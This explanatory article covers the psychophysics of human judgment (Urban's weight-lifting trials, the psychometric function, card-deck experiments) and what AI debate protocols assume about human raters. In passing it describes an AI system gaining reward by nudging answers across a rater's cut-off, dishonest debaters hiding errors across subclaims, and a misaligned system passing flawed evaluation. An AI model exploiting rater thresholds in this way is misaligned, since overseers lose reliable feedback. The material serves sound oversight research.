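# How smoothly human judgments respond to small changes in the evidence

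## What it means for a judgment to respond smoothly

When the evidence for a claim grows slightly stronger, a person's judgment of that claim may move slightly, stay where it was, or flip. For well over a century, psychologists have studied which of these happens, at first with simple sensations such as the heaviness of a weight, and later with beliefs, verdicts and choices. The question now also matters in practice to people who build AI systems, because they train and check those systems with human judgments.

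A nurse reads a chatbot's answer about whether two medicines are safe to combine, and she has to say whether the answer is correct. She can't look it up and has only the track record of a service that checks such answers. Of the answers it approved in the past, 70 in 100 turned out to be right. Suppose she says no at 70 but would say yes if the record were 95 in 100. If we raised the record from 70 to 95 one point at a time, her answer would change somewhere along the way. She might say no to everything up to 79 and yes to everything from 80. Or her answer might vary from day to day, so that over many days she would say yes to a 75 about a third of the time and to an 85 about two thirds of the time.

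The difference matters to anyone who trains an AI system on the nurse's answers. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe the basic method, which is to ask people many questions about what is better or worse, fit a model to their answers, and then optimize the AI system to score well under that model. They also point out that a system trained this way might have no notion of truth apart from whatever people say is best. If the nurse's verdict flips between 79 and 80, the system gains a full verdict by making a 79 look like an 80, but nothing by actually improving a 60 to a 75. With the nurse who wavers, the system gains something from both changes, and far more from the real improvement.

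Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgments also enter at every stage of the training meant to make AI systems behave as people want, from the choice of data to audits and live supervision. They list "biased and context-sensitive judgement" among five bottlenecks. Errors in human judgment matter more if AI systems take over safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a stage at which people mostly evaluate research that AI systems produce. People make systematic errors on some of those tasks, and an over-optimistic assessment could put a misaligned system into use before anyone catches the mistake.

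One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works with judges above some level of ability and fails below it, though they call this only an intuition. The mathematical guarantees for debate rely on limits to how much an answer can change when its inputs change slightly.

### Verdicts, ratings and curves

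The nurse is a *judge*, meaning anyone who gives a verdict or rating based on evidence. A judge who labels data or compares AI answers is a *rater*. The nurse's yes or no is a *verdict*, a choice between categories. If the form had asked how likely the answer was to be correct, from 0 to 100, she would have given a *rating*.

A judge's *response curve* plots her ratings against the strength of the evidence. A single yes-or-no verdict can't change gradually, so for verdicts the curve shows the share that are yes. That share can come from many judges who each answer once or from one judge who answers many times, and treating the two as the same causes a good deal of confusion.

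*Steepness* is how far the response moves per unit of change in the evidence. A *jump* is a large change in response over a very small change in evidence; psychologists also use the terms "threshold" and "cliff effect". The *cut-off* is the level of evidence or belief at which the verdict switches. The nurse may believe the 79% exactly as stated and still refuse to say yes to anything under 80, so her verdicts can jump without a jump in her beliefs.

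Suppose the note had read "wrong 20 times in 100" instead of "right 80 times in 100". The evidence is the same, so if her answer changes, that is a *wording effect*, or framing. Wording effects belong to a larger family of distortions. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that these distortions contaminate the feedback that trains commercial AI systems. For example, irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences, and an arbitrary starting number pulls their estimates toward it.

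Noise, by contrast, scatters answers in no consistent direction. If the nurse says yes to a value of 80 on Monday and no to the same value on Thursday, that is *within-judge noise*. If she says yes and a colleague says no, that is *between-judge noise*, even if each would always repeat her own answer.

Smoothness alone doesn't make a judgment good. A judge who rates every claim at 50 has a perfectly smooth response curve, but her ratings are useless because they don't depend on the evidence.

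### Steepness depends on the scale

Evidence adds up in *log-odds* rather than in percentages. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of a claim's probability to the probability of its opposite. Say the nurse learns one more fact, of a kind that turns up twice as often with right answers as with wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, this fact doubles her odds wherever she starts, adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log-odds. If she started at 50%, she should now be at 67%. If she started at 98%, or odds of 49 to 1, she should now be at 98 to 1, or just under 99%.

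Suppose two judges each go from saying yes 20% of the time to saying yes 60% of the time. The first does so as the probability supported by the evidence rises from 50% to 67%, and the second as it rises from 98% to 99%. The first judge's yes rate rises by about 2.4 percentage points for each point of probability, and the second's by about 40. Measured in log-odds, however, their responses are about equally steep, because the odds roughly double in both cases. Whether the second judge is too sensitive or suitably attentive to the evidence depends on which scale you think she should use.

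Rescaling can't remove a true break, though. If a judge says no to everything below 80% and yes to everything at 80% or above, the judge's answers will jump on either scale.

### Ten judges with fixed cut-offs

Suppose there are ten nurses instead of one, and each always applies the same cut-off. The first says yes whenever the evidence is at 50% or more, the second at 55% or more, and so on in increments of five percentage points up to the last, whose cut-off is 95%. Each nurse's own curve is a step, because she never says yes below her cut-off and always says yes at or above it.

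Of the ten nurses, one says yes at 50%, five at 74%, six at 76% and all ten at 95%. Overall, the share saying yes rises roughly steadily, by about two percentage points for each point of evidence.

Between 74% and 76%, the share of yes verdicts rises from 50% to 60% because the nurse with the 75% cut-off switches from no to yes. The other nine give the same answer as before. Someone who saw only the shares might wrongly conclude that people had become a little more willing to say yes. With a thousand nurses and evenly spaced cut-offs, the steps in the group's curve would be too small to see, but each nurse would still switch abruptly from no to yes.

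### One judge with noise

Go back to a single judge with cut-off *c*, and let her be unsteady. Each time she sees an item with evidence *x*, her impression of it is off by a random amount, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. She says yes if the impression reaches *c*. Her chance of saying yes is then

Φ((*x* − *c*)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. The result is an S-shaped curve. It passes through 50% at *x* = *c* and is steepest there, with a slope of 1/(σ√(2π)), or roughly 0.4/σ. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* fits a curve of this family, with the same link between slope and σ, to people's comparisons of two angles.

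A one-point change in the evidence near the cut-off moves the yes-rate by about 4 percentage points when σ is 10 points, and by about 20 when σ is 2. As σ shrinks toward zero, the S-shaped curve approaches the step in the previous example.

When a judge can answer only yes or no, noise makes her curve gentler but her answers less reliable, and she can't have the first without the second. Suppose the cut-off is 75% and she sees an item at 80% on two separate occasions. With σ at 10, she says yes 69% of the time, and her two answers differ in 43% of such pairs. With σ at 2, she says yes more than 99% of the time, and her answers differ in about one pair in 80. If she gives a rating instead, she can respond to a small change in the evidence with no noise at all, for example by moving from 79 to 80.

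### The psychometric function

This way of studying judges comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to sensations. Psychophysicists call the S-curve the *psychometric function*. Wichmann and Hill's *The psychometric function I* defines it as the relation between an observer's performance and a physical quantity of the stimulus, such as the contrast of an image. Murray and Link's *Measuring Psychological Magnitudes* credits the psychologist F. M. Urban with introducing it.

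Urban (1908), in *The Application of Statistical Methods to the Problems of Psychophysics*, had seven people lift brass cylinders that looked and felt the same. A screen hid the cylinders, and a metronome set the pace. Each person lifted a weight of 100 grams and then a second one of 84, 88, 92, 96, 100, 104 or 108 grams, and said whether the second was heavier or lighter, guessing if they noticed no difference. One subject made 3,150 comparisons, or 450 for each weight, and another made 2,100, or 300 for each weight. Psychologists call this the method of constant stimuli, in which the experimenter fixes a few levels in advance and collects many answers at each.

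One record sheet in the book covers five rounds with a single subject, about three minutes of lifting. The subject called the 84-gram cylinder heavier than the 100-gram one in one round, the 88-gram cylinder in one, the 92-gram cylinder in three, and every cylinder from 96 grams up in all five. The answers for the 92-gram cylinder were heavier, heavier, lighter, lighter, heavier, and this variation is almost entirely within-judge noise. The sheet also shows a bias, since the subject called the 96-gram cylinder heavier than the 100-gram one every time, and Urban found that people generally overestimated the second weight. Bias affects the position of a judge's curve, which is separate from its steepness. Confidence did not distinguish good answers from bad ones, and a few subjects called the same weight both heavier and lighter within one series, with more than ordinary confidence both times.

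Urban assumed that the curve was smooth because the mathematics required it, rather than discovering that it was. He ran a sixth-degree polynomial through each subject's seven points. For five of the seven subjects, the polynomial went below zero or above one, which is impossible for a probability. Because his weights were 4 grams apart, he could not have seen a sudden break between two neighboring ones.

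Modern practice uses better-behaved curves and adds room for carelessness. Wichmann and Hill write the function as

ψ(*x*) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)*F*(*x*; α, β)

Here *F* is an S-curve whose position and steepness depend on α and β, γ is the success rate from pure guessing, and λ is the lapse rate, the share of trials on which the observer errs however strong the stimulus. They show why λ matters with an observer who completes six blocks of 50 trials and makes no mistakes in the last block. Suppose the observer blinks on the last trial and guesses wrong, so that the block drops from 100% correct to 98%. If the analyst has fixed λ at zero, the fitted slope falls from 1.045 to 0.560, which makes the observer's judgments look more gradual than they are. If λ may vary between 0 and 0.06, the slope is 1.062.

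### What an average hides

Differences between judges flatten a group's average curve, just as noise flattens an individual's. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* illustrates this with five people whose error rates climb equally steeply as problems get harder, but start climbing at different levels of difficulty. Their average curve is much shallower than any of the five individual curves. In this case, it works better to average the difficulties at which each person reaches 10% errors, then do the same for 30%, 50% and so on, but this requires a separate curve for each person.

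Averaging can distort more than a curve's steepness. In the textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, Farrell and Lewandowsky simulate 100 learners who stay at chance until some moment of insight and then improve in a nearly straight line. The average is a smooth, gradual curve that none of the learners follows, yet it closely resembles real results from rats. The chapter also includes a rule from the psychologist William Estes that a curve keeps its shape under averaging if each of its parameters either stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on *x*. In Φ((*x* − *c*)/σ), both parameters are inside the function, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the curve keeps its shape.

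If the judges' cut-offs are normally distributed with mean *m* and standard deviation τ, and each judge has normal noise with standard deviation σ, then the group's curve is Φ((*x* − *m*)/√(σ² + τ²)). The curve depends on the two variances only through their sum.

In one hypothetical panel of nurses, each nurse is consistent (σ = 2), but they disagree widely about the cut-off (τ = 10). In a second panel, each nurse is erratic (σ = 10), but they nearly agree about the cut-off (τ = 2). Because σ² + τ² = 104 for both panels, their group curves are identical at every level of evidence. If each nurse judges one item once, the panels can't be told apart, however many nurses take part. But if every nurse judges an item at the average cut-off twice, about 9% of the first panel will contradict themselves, compared with 49% of the second.

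A smooth average is no evidence that individuals respond smoothly, and studies of how researchers interpret statistical results include a real case of a misleading average. To find out whether individual judgments change abruptly, an experimenter needs repeated answers from the same people at closely spaced levels of evidence.

Comparing yes-rates at nearby levels takes many judgments. Around the cut-off, the yes-rate of a judge with a σ of 2 differs by about 20 points between two levels one point apart, and it takes about 50 judgments at each level for that difference to be twice its standard error. For a judge with a σ of 10, the difference is 4 points, and reaching the same ratio takes about 1,250 judgments at each level. Fitting one curve through all the levels reduces the number needed, but it assumes that the curve is smooth, which is the question being tested. Judges may also remember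 earlier items. A person can lift the same cylinder hundreds of times without recognizing it, but a nurse who reads the same chatbot answer twice may repeat what she said before.

Ratings offer a partial way around this, as research on speech shows. The sounds "b" and "p" differ mainly in how soon the voice starts, which is at about 0 milliseconds for "b" and about 40 for "p", with the boundary near 20. Listeners who must choose between them switch sharply at the boundary, and for years researchers took this as proof that hearing is all-or-none. Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks*, argue that the sharpness of the switch does not show whether hearing is graded or all-or-none. A listener who hears fine gradations can still switch sharply when forced to choose, for example by always naming the likelier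 sound. An all-or-none listener with noisy hearing appears to switch gradually once the answers are pooled.

They recommend letting listeners mark a point on a line between the two sounds. A noisy all-or-none listener should then put marks near the ends, sometimes the wrong end, while a listener who hears gradations should put ambiguous sounds near the middle. The same check would work on the nurse. If her ratings rise only from 79 to 80 while her verdict goes from no to yes, her beliefs are changing smoothly and the jump comes from how she decides.

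## What AI debate protocols assume about human judgment

The two AI systems in a debate narrow their disagreement to a point small enough for a person to settle. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on work that people can't check in full. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with a large change to a program. One system writes the new code and another reviews it. The reviewer objects that a function returns the wrong value. The coder defends the function by tracing through it, the reviewer disputes what a library does at one step, and the coder quotes the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can check the version without reading the rest of the code, and the answer decides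 which system earns the reward.

In two protocols with published proofs, the limit on how far slightly different answers can shift the result applies to the way the debate combines answers, not to the people who give them. (Debate also makes assumptions about the machines. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops a method with a single AI system, because debate needs two equally able ones, one of them truthful.)

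### People as a source of random answers

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She gives an AI system a plan in plain language: find the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. People will differ in judging whether a study has a clear flaw, so the paper models human judgment as a source of random yes-or-no answers. Each question has a fixed probability of a yes, and each answer is drawn independently.

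The model does not distinguish between sources of randomness. If 75% of answers are yes, the raters may disagree with one another, or each may waver from day to day. The two panels of nurses with identical group curves would count as the same source, even though the nurses on one panel are each consistent but disagree with one another, while those on the other are erratic but nearly agree.

The debate runs like this:

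1. Debater A works through the plan. At each judgment step, A states the probability that a person would say yes. For one study, A puts the chance that a rater sees a clear flaw at 3/4.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two, drops any whole part, and records a yes if the result is no higher than A's stated probability. One honestly random number is enough to make the result random, so neither debater can steer the answer.
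3. Debater B lets the step pass or challenges it.
4. If B challenges, the debate stops and the question goes to human raters. A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to A's prediction, and B wins if it isn't.
5. If B never challenges, A's final answer stands.

People answer at most one question per debate, though they answer it many times. The number of answers doesn't grow with the length of the plan, and an honest debater needs little more computation than the work itself. "Doubly-efficient" refers to these two properties.

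Debater A wins a challenge by predicting what people will say. If three quarters of raters see a flaw in a sound study, A wins by predicting 3/4. The protocol stops a debater from misreporting human judgment, but it doesn't correct that judgment when it is wrong. One open problem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues list is how to handle sources that answer some questions incorrectly.

### The K-Lipschitz condition

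Raters can't measure a yes-rate exactly, so A can make every prediction slightly wrong without any challenge exposing the error. Suppose a plan has 100 questions, and its conclusion is yes only if every answer is yes. Everyone would say yes to all of them. If A predicts a yes-rate of 99% instead of 100% for each question, the chance that the conclusion is yes falls from 100% to about 37%, so the conclusion will probably be wrong.

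Definition 6.1 in the paper rules out plans that are this sensitive. Call the plan *M*, the human source *O*, and any other source *O*′. The plan is *K-Lipschitz* at *O* if, for every *O*′,

sup over *x* of |P[*M* with *O* says yes to *x*] − P[*M* with *O*′ says yes to *x*]| < *K* · sup over *z* of |P[*O* says yes to *z*] − P[*O*′ says yes to *z*]|

Here *x* is the problem the plan works on, *z* is a question put to people, and "sup" means, roughly, the largest value. If other raters replace the first group, and their yes-rates differ from the first group's by at most δ on every question, the plan's chance of concluding yes may change by no more than *K* times δ.

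A plan that picks one of its questions at random and returns the answer has a *K* of about 1, while the plan that needs 100 yeses has a *K* of about 100. A majority vote among many raters can also have a high *K*, because a small shift in opinion can sharply change the likely result when raters are almost evenly split. Any plan with *T* steps meets the condition with some *K* on the order of *T*, but the number of human answers grows with *K*², so the method saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*.

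The condition constrains the plan and doesn't require a person to respond smoothly to evidence. In the proof, a human source is a list of questions with a yes-rate for each, and neighboring questions can have very different rates. The nurse who says no to everything up to 79 and yes to everything from 80 has a yes-rate of 0 for a question about a 79 and 1 for a question about an 80. The proof holds for her as well as for a nurse who wavers, because her jump is between two questions and Definition 6.1 compares two sources on the same question.

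A wording effect, by contrast, is a change of source. Suppose 75% of raters see a flaw when the form asks whether the study has one, but only 70% do when it asks whether the study's methods are sound. The plan's steps stay the same, but the human judgments it relies on change from *O* to *O*′, by five points on this question. If no other question moves further, the conclusion's probability moves by at most 5*K* points. That limit is a modest five points when *K* is 1, but when *K* is 20 it is 100 points, which rules nothing out. Experiments on wording can therefore supply the size of δ, but *K* has to be worked out from the plan.

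The wording also has to stay fixed within a debate. If A learned to predict answers to the first form and the raters receive the second, A will say 75%, the raters will say 70%, and A will lose despite answering honestly.

### Twenty million answers

In step 4, the paper lets A's prediction miss the measured yes-rate by less than 1/(4*d*), where *d* is 150*K*, rounded up. To measure the rate, the protocol collects *r* = 192*d*² ln 100 answers to the disputed question, where ln 100 is about 4.6.

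With *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. If A predicted 75%, the raters' share must fall between about 74.83% and 75.17%. The protocol requires 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 20 million, answers, all to a single question about a single study. With *K* = 2 it would require about 80 million. With these sample sizes, the protocol outputs yes at least 3/5 of the time when the right answer is yes and at most 2/5 of the time when it is no. Repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome widens that gap.

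These constants were chosen to make the proof's algebra easy, not optimized. The proof also works for *K* = 1 with *d* = 10 instead of 150. The honest side then wins only slightly more than half the time in the worst case, but the tolerance widens to 2.5 points and *r* drops to about 88,000. The proof's general-purpose bound on sampling error is also loose. For a yes-rate near 75%, an ordinary normal approximation gives the same precision with about 6,500 answers. That is still a lot of people for one question, and a three-point drift in how they read it would be enough to defeat an honest debater.

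Irving and others also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. The constants in the Lean version differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's guide, the checked proof covers correctness and the number of questions asked, but not the other computing resources used. The checked proof applies the Lipschitz condition to one input at a time instead of all inputs at once, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

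### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate requires A to write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any step. Other forms of debate avoid this by recursion. A splits a claim into subclaims, B picks one to dispute, A splits that one, and so on. The debaters therefore write out only one path through the argument.

Recursion has a weakness known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose A claims that a huge number is prime when it is in fact the product of two large primes. A splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims of each one that it contains no factor. Both debaters can use a standard test to learn that the number isn't prime, so both know that one of these claims is false. But finding the false one means factoring the number, which neither can do in any reasonable time. B has to pick an interval to challenge, will almost certainly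 pick the wrong one, and loses.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, splits the claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw. If there are *q* intervals and he has no idea which contains the factor, he can give each a probability of 1/*q*. Alice, who doesn't know where the factor is either, then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong.

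Alice first answers the main question, and Bob states a probability for it. In each round, Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims. Bob estimates the probability of each subclaim in turn, given the answers drawn for the earlier ones. The protocol draws each answer at random from Bob's probability, then works out whether the claim follows from the answers. On average, the result should match the probability Bob gave the claim a round earlier. If it doesn't, Alice gains in proportion to the gap if she called the direction of his error correctly, and loses if she called it wrongly. She then picks one subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a person's answer replaces Bob's estimates.

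Unlike the caffeine protocol, this one assumes a person always gives the same answer to the same question, and all the probabilities in it are Bob's.

### The ρ-stability condition

Bob can cheat by spreading a large error across many subclaims. Say the main claim is true and he calls it 50% likely. To look consistent in the next round, he needs subclaim probabilities that imply 50%. If the main claim's probability is sensitive enough to those of the subclaims, he can lower each one by only a percentage point or two, and Alice won't find any single estimate that is badly wrong.

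*ρ-stability* limits how fragile the argument may be. Definition 5.3 in the July 2026 revision of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in effect requires that, for any probabilities Bob might give, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The argument for this requirement is that people already distrust conclusions that a small change in the evidence could overturn. For example, scientists who pool many studies commonly drop each one in turn to see whether the overall result holds.

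The earlier version of Definition 5.3 used conditional probabilities, so it covered only estimates in which each subclaim stayed within ε of the truth whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims. The revised version uses marginal probabilities (each subclaim's overall chance of being wrong) because errors in different subclaims can occur together.

Suppose a claim holds if most of three studies are sound, and all three are. If Bob gives each study an independent 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that at least two are flawed is 2.8%. He could instead give each pair of studies a 5% chance of being the only two flawed. Each study still has a 10% chance of being flawed, but the chance that at least two are flawed rises to 15%. The old definition excluded such estimates because some of their conditional probabilities are far from the truth. For instance, if the first study is flawed and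 the second isn't, the third is certain to be flawed. With ε at 10%, the majority vote has a ρ of 0.28 under the old definition and 1.5 under the new one. In the proof, Alice pursues the subclaim whose marginal probability is furthest from the truth, which here is off by only ten percentage points. The proof therefore needs a limit that covers every estimate Bob can give while keeping his marginal errors that small.

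### Majorities, chains and cut-offs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that rests on a majority of studies. When two thirds of them agree, ρ is 4.

To see why, let *N* be the number of studies and *a* the share that truly support the claim, with *a* above one half. Each supporting study's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, so on average at most *aN*ε of them are wrong. To overturn the majority, at least (*a* − 1/2)*N* must be wrong at once. An average of *aN*ε can't produce that many errors more often than *aN*ε divided by (*a* − 1/2)*N*, and Bob can reach this limit by making his errors come in groups of exactly the size he needs. So

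ρ = *a*/(*a* − 1/2)

For *a* = 2/3 this gives 4, and for *a* = 0.51 it gives 51. The calculation is an instance of *fractional block sensitivity*, a known quantity in the theory of yes-or-no functions. The revised paper shows that ρ-stability is equivalent to a limit on that quantity.

| Share of studies that agree | ρ | Highest chance of a wrong majority when each answer is wrong 1% of the time | Honest prover's reward after three splits |
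|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2% | 1/16 |
| 90% | 2.25 | 2.25% | about 1/26 |
| 66.7% | 4 | 4% | 1/256 |
| 55% | 11 | 11% | about 1/15,000 |
| 51% | 51 | 51% | about 1/6.8 million |

A majority rule has a cut-off at one half, so the verdict on a body of studies jumps when support crosses that line. The jump is a problem only for claims whose support is near one half, because the definition concerns stability around the correct answers. If 90% of the studies agree, the rule's instability at 51% makes little difference. The same is true of other cut-offs. If a claim needs support from more than a share *c* of the studies, ρ is *a*/(*a* − *c*), which is small unless *a* is close to *c*.

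A chain of reasoning has no such safe region. If a claim needs all *q* of its subclaims, a single wrong answer is enough to make the conclusion wrong. Bob can arrange for no two errors to coincide, which makes the conclusion wrong up to *q* times as often as any one subclaim, so ρ = *q*. An argument with 20 necessary steps, each wrong 1% of the time, can fail 20% of the time. Mathematical proofs have this form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many noisy pieces of evidence.

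### Why the rewards shrink

The last column of the table follows from how the protocol sets its stakes. The human answer at the bottom of the debate has a stake of 1, and the stake is multiplied by 1/ρ at each level up, reaching 1/ρ^(*d*+1) for Alice's opening answer, where *d* is now the number of times the debate splits a claim.

Suppose the argument multiplies errors by at most 4 (ρ = 4) and Bob is wrong about the main claim by 50 points. To stay consistent, he must be wrong by at least 12.5 points on some subclaim, and Alice picks that one. If he keeps his answers consistent, his error can fall to about 3 points after two splits and 0.8 points after three, where a person's answer exposes it. At equal stakes, he would lose only 0.8 points there, far less than he gained by lying about the main claim. Raising the stakes fourfold at each level offsets the shrinking error, so Bob no longer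 gains by lying.

Training gets its signal from the honest prover's expected reward, which is 1/ρ^(*d*+1). That signal takes on the order of ρ^*d* debates to appear, or about 64 debates with three splits and a ρ of 4. Plain recursive debate over 60 studies, with the opponent choosing at random what to dispute, would need about 60³, or 216,000. If every subclaim in an argument is necessary, ρ equals *q*, and there is no reduction in the number of debates.

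The proof assumes that the people at the bottom make no mistakes, but any they do make are multiplied in the same way. If their answers are wrong with probability *h*, the conclusion can be wrong with probability up to ρ^*d* times *h*. With a ρ of 4 and three splits, *h* must be below about 0.16% to keep that worst case below 10%. Asking several people helps when their errors are random and independent, but not when most of them make the same mistake.

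### Which guarantee needs stability

The paper proves results about both honest and dishonest provers. In the honest case, if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can secure her reward against any Bob, however much computing power he uses. If her argument is not stable enough, Bob can defeat it by giving slightly low estimates, and a true claim goes unrewarded.

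The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds whether or not her argument is stable. Averaged over questions, her reward can't exceed 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small amount η, which Bob can shrink by using more computation. An obfuscated argument doesn't help Alice, since neither she nor Bob can tell his estimates from the truth. So an unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but doesn't let a dishonest prover win.

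The rewards favor correct answers on average, but a given debate can still end with the wrong winner. Bob's computing must grow in proportion to 1/η², and his estimates are useful only if η is much smaller than 1/ρ^(*d*+1). With a ρ of 51 and three splits, η must be well under one in seven million. The version of the paper before the July 2026 revision also describes how to make unstable arguments stable by voting across many independent pieces of evidence for each claim. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check.

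In the mathematics, a fixed program decides whether the subclaims support the claim. In a real debate over a scientific question, a person, or a model that imitates one, might have to decide. That judge's response curve would then also have to be stable. A judge who accepts a conclusion when six of ten studies hold up but rejects it when five do would act like the majority rule in the table.

### Where the safety case relies on people

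UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has sketched how an AI company might use debate in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. In the sketch, the company uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent works in a data center with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. Debate supplies the training reward, and training continues while the company uses the agent.

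The sketch compares debate with an ideal but impractical process in which people would judge every branch of every possible argument. Debate should give nearly the same results with a fraction of the work. This is useful only if the ideal process mostly reaches true conclusions, and two of the claims supporting that condition concern human judgment and stability.

Debate protocols assume, among other things, that the human judges' answers are good enough. UK AISI expects random errors to cancel out over the course of training but worries about systematic ones, such as shared biases. Since a model would stand in for the judges during training, its errors in imitating them matter too. Trial debates could provide evidence about how accurate the answers are, and in fields like mathematics people's answers could be compared with known truths. But results from mathematics may not carry over to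 questions without a checkable answer, and nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. UK AISI expects showing that the answers are good enough to be among the hardest parts of the safety case.

Debate also needs stability, meaning that small disturbances to the process must not change the outcome. Training only approximates the best possible play, so debate reproduces a slightly disturbed version of the ideal process. UK AISI's sketch has a box for the evidence behind each claim, but the box for stability is blank. UK AISI adds that prover-estimator debate may not need stability to be safe, because the protocol gives no answer to unstable questions.

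The list of open problems from UK AISI's alignment team includes whether stability is a problem in practice. The team proposes to test this by making small changes and measuring the effect on the results, with both human and AI subjects. It also asks for theorems that would turn unstable arguments into stable ones, as already exist for some kinds of computation. The team expects most real arguments to have at least one fragile point. For example, a debater might restate the question before presenting plenty of independent evidence, and a mistake in the restatement would ruin everything after it.

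### Assuming that people are sometimes just wrong

A limit on small errors everywhere doesn't help with large errors in a few places. If nearly every rater misreads a certain type of statistical table, their yes-rate on questions about it may be off by 90 points, and a low *K* or ρ offers little comfort. In another post for UK AISI, Irving starts from a different assumption, that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which ones. (In ρ-stability, ε was the chance that any one answer is wrong. Here it is a share of the questions.)

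In Irving's protocol, Bob, the debater who attacks Alice's claim, chooses which human answers to treat as errors. He picks a set containing at most a fraction ε of all questions, and whenever the debate turns to one of them, he may replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If he can overturn Alice's claim this way, she loses, because errors that the assumption allows could have produced it. With unlimited computing on both sides, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives every allowed set of errors. In the comments on its research agenda, UK AISI describes a version that would report uncertainty when the choice of errors could flip the answer.

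Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so that Bob may rewrite ten answers. He can defeat any claim that depends on a single question. He can also defeat a claim that needs a majority of 60 studies if 40 support it, because changing ten answers makes the vote 30 to 30. If 41 support it, the claim keeps its majority, 31 to 29. The result depends on the margin in whole answers, not on whether people's judgments change smoothly or jump.

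The assumption needs a definition of "all questions". Irving points out that this could mean the questions people ordinarily meet or the very different set they face once trained debaters have steered the argument. People might be right about 99% of ordinary questions while debaters learn to send them almost nothing but the other 1%. The debaters' behavior shows which questions they steer people toward, but it is still an assumption that people are wrong on only a fraction ε of those questions.

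Bob's task is also hard to carry out. A list of every question he wants to rewrite would be far too long, so Irving proposes freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, right after the main question appears. Cliff is consulted about each human question as it comes up and is reset every time, which keeps his choices consistent. He is also tested on random questions to make sure that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to foresee much of the debate, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid that. He suspects, without much confidence, that something useful still holds for debaters with limited computing in general.

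A commenter on the post raised a more basic objection, that almost any specific question depends on a tiny share of all possible questions. If Bob picks his set after seeing the main question, as Cliff does, he may be able to change every human answer that bears on it, and then Alice can win only with what she can prove unaided. A smaller ε would let him change fewer answers, but the commenter also doubted that experiments could measure ε where nobody knows the true answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could supply better answers for comparison, at least if the distribution of questions is known. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its work and then lower it a little. This would base ε on what the system needs to be useful rather than on how often people are wrong.

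## Card-deck experiments: how far beliefs move on weak and strong evidence

If a person judges whether the evidence in a debate supports its conclusion, the outcome depends on how far her belief moves when the evidence changes. To measure that movement, experimenters need evidence whose exact strength they know, so they use decks of cards.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2024), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler told 500 people recruited online about two decks of cards, one green and one purple. In one round, the green deck might hold 202 spades and 135 diamonds, and the purple deck the reverse. A computer picked a deck at random, drew one card from it and showed the card's suit. The participant then stated the probability that the card came from each deck. Five randomly chosen participants received a bonus of either $10 or $100, and accurate answers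 raised their chance of getting $100.

Both decks were equally likely at the start, so by Bayes' rule the probability of the green deck after drawing a spade is 202/337, or about 60%. The card's *strength*, *S*, is how far it should move the log-odds, here ln(202/135), or 0.40. Across rounds, *S* ranged from 0.02, where a card makes one deck 50.5% likely, to 3.00, where it makes one deck about 95% likely.

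Earlier experiments of this type had mostly found that people adjust their beliefs too little, but those experiments had used fairly strong evidence. In the studies that the economist Daniel Benjamin surveyed in 2019, a single symmetric signal, comparable to one card, always supported one side with a probability of at least 60%. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people adjust too little to strong cards, but that they adjust too much to weak ones.

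### The fitted rule

A participant who moves from 50% to 60% has shifted her log-odds by 0.405, so she has treated the card as if its strength were 0.405. Averaged over participants, this perceived strength closely followed the rule

perceived strength = 0.88 × *S*^0.76

For someone who followed Bayes' rule, both constants would be 1. Evidence that justifies a 51% belief in one deck has a strength of ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.040. The formula converts this to a perceived strength of 0.076, which corresponds to a belief of about 52%. Evidence that justifies a 90% belief has a strength of 2.20 but a perceived strength of 1.60, so the belief reaches only about 83%.

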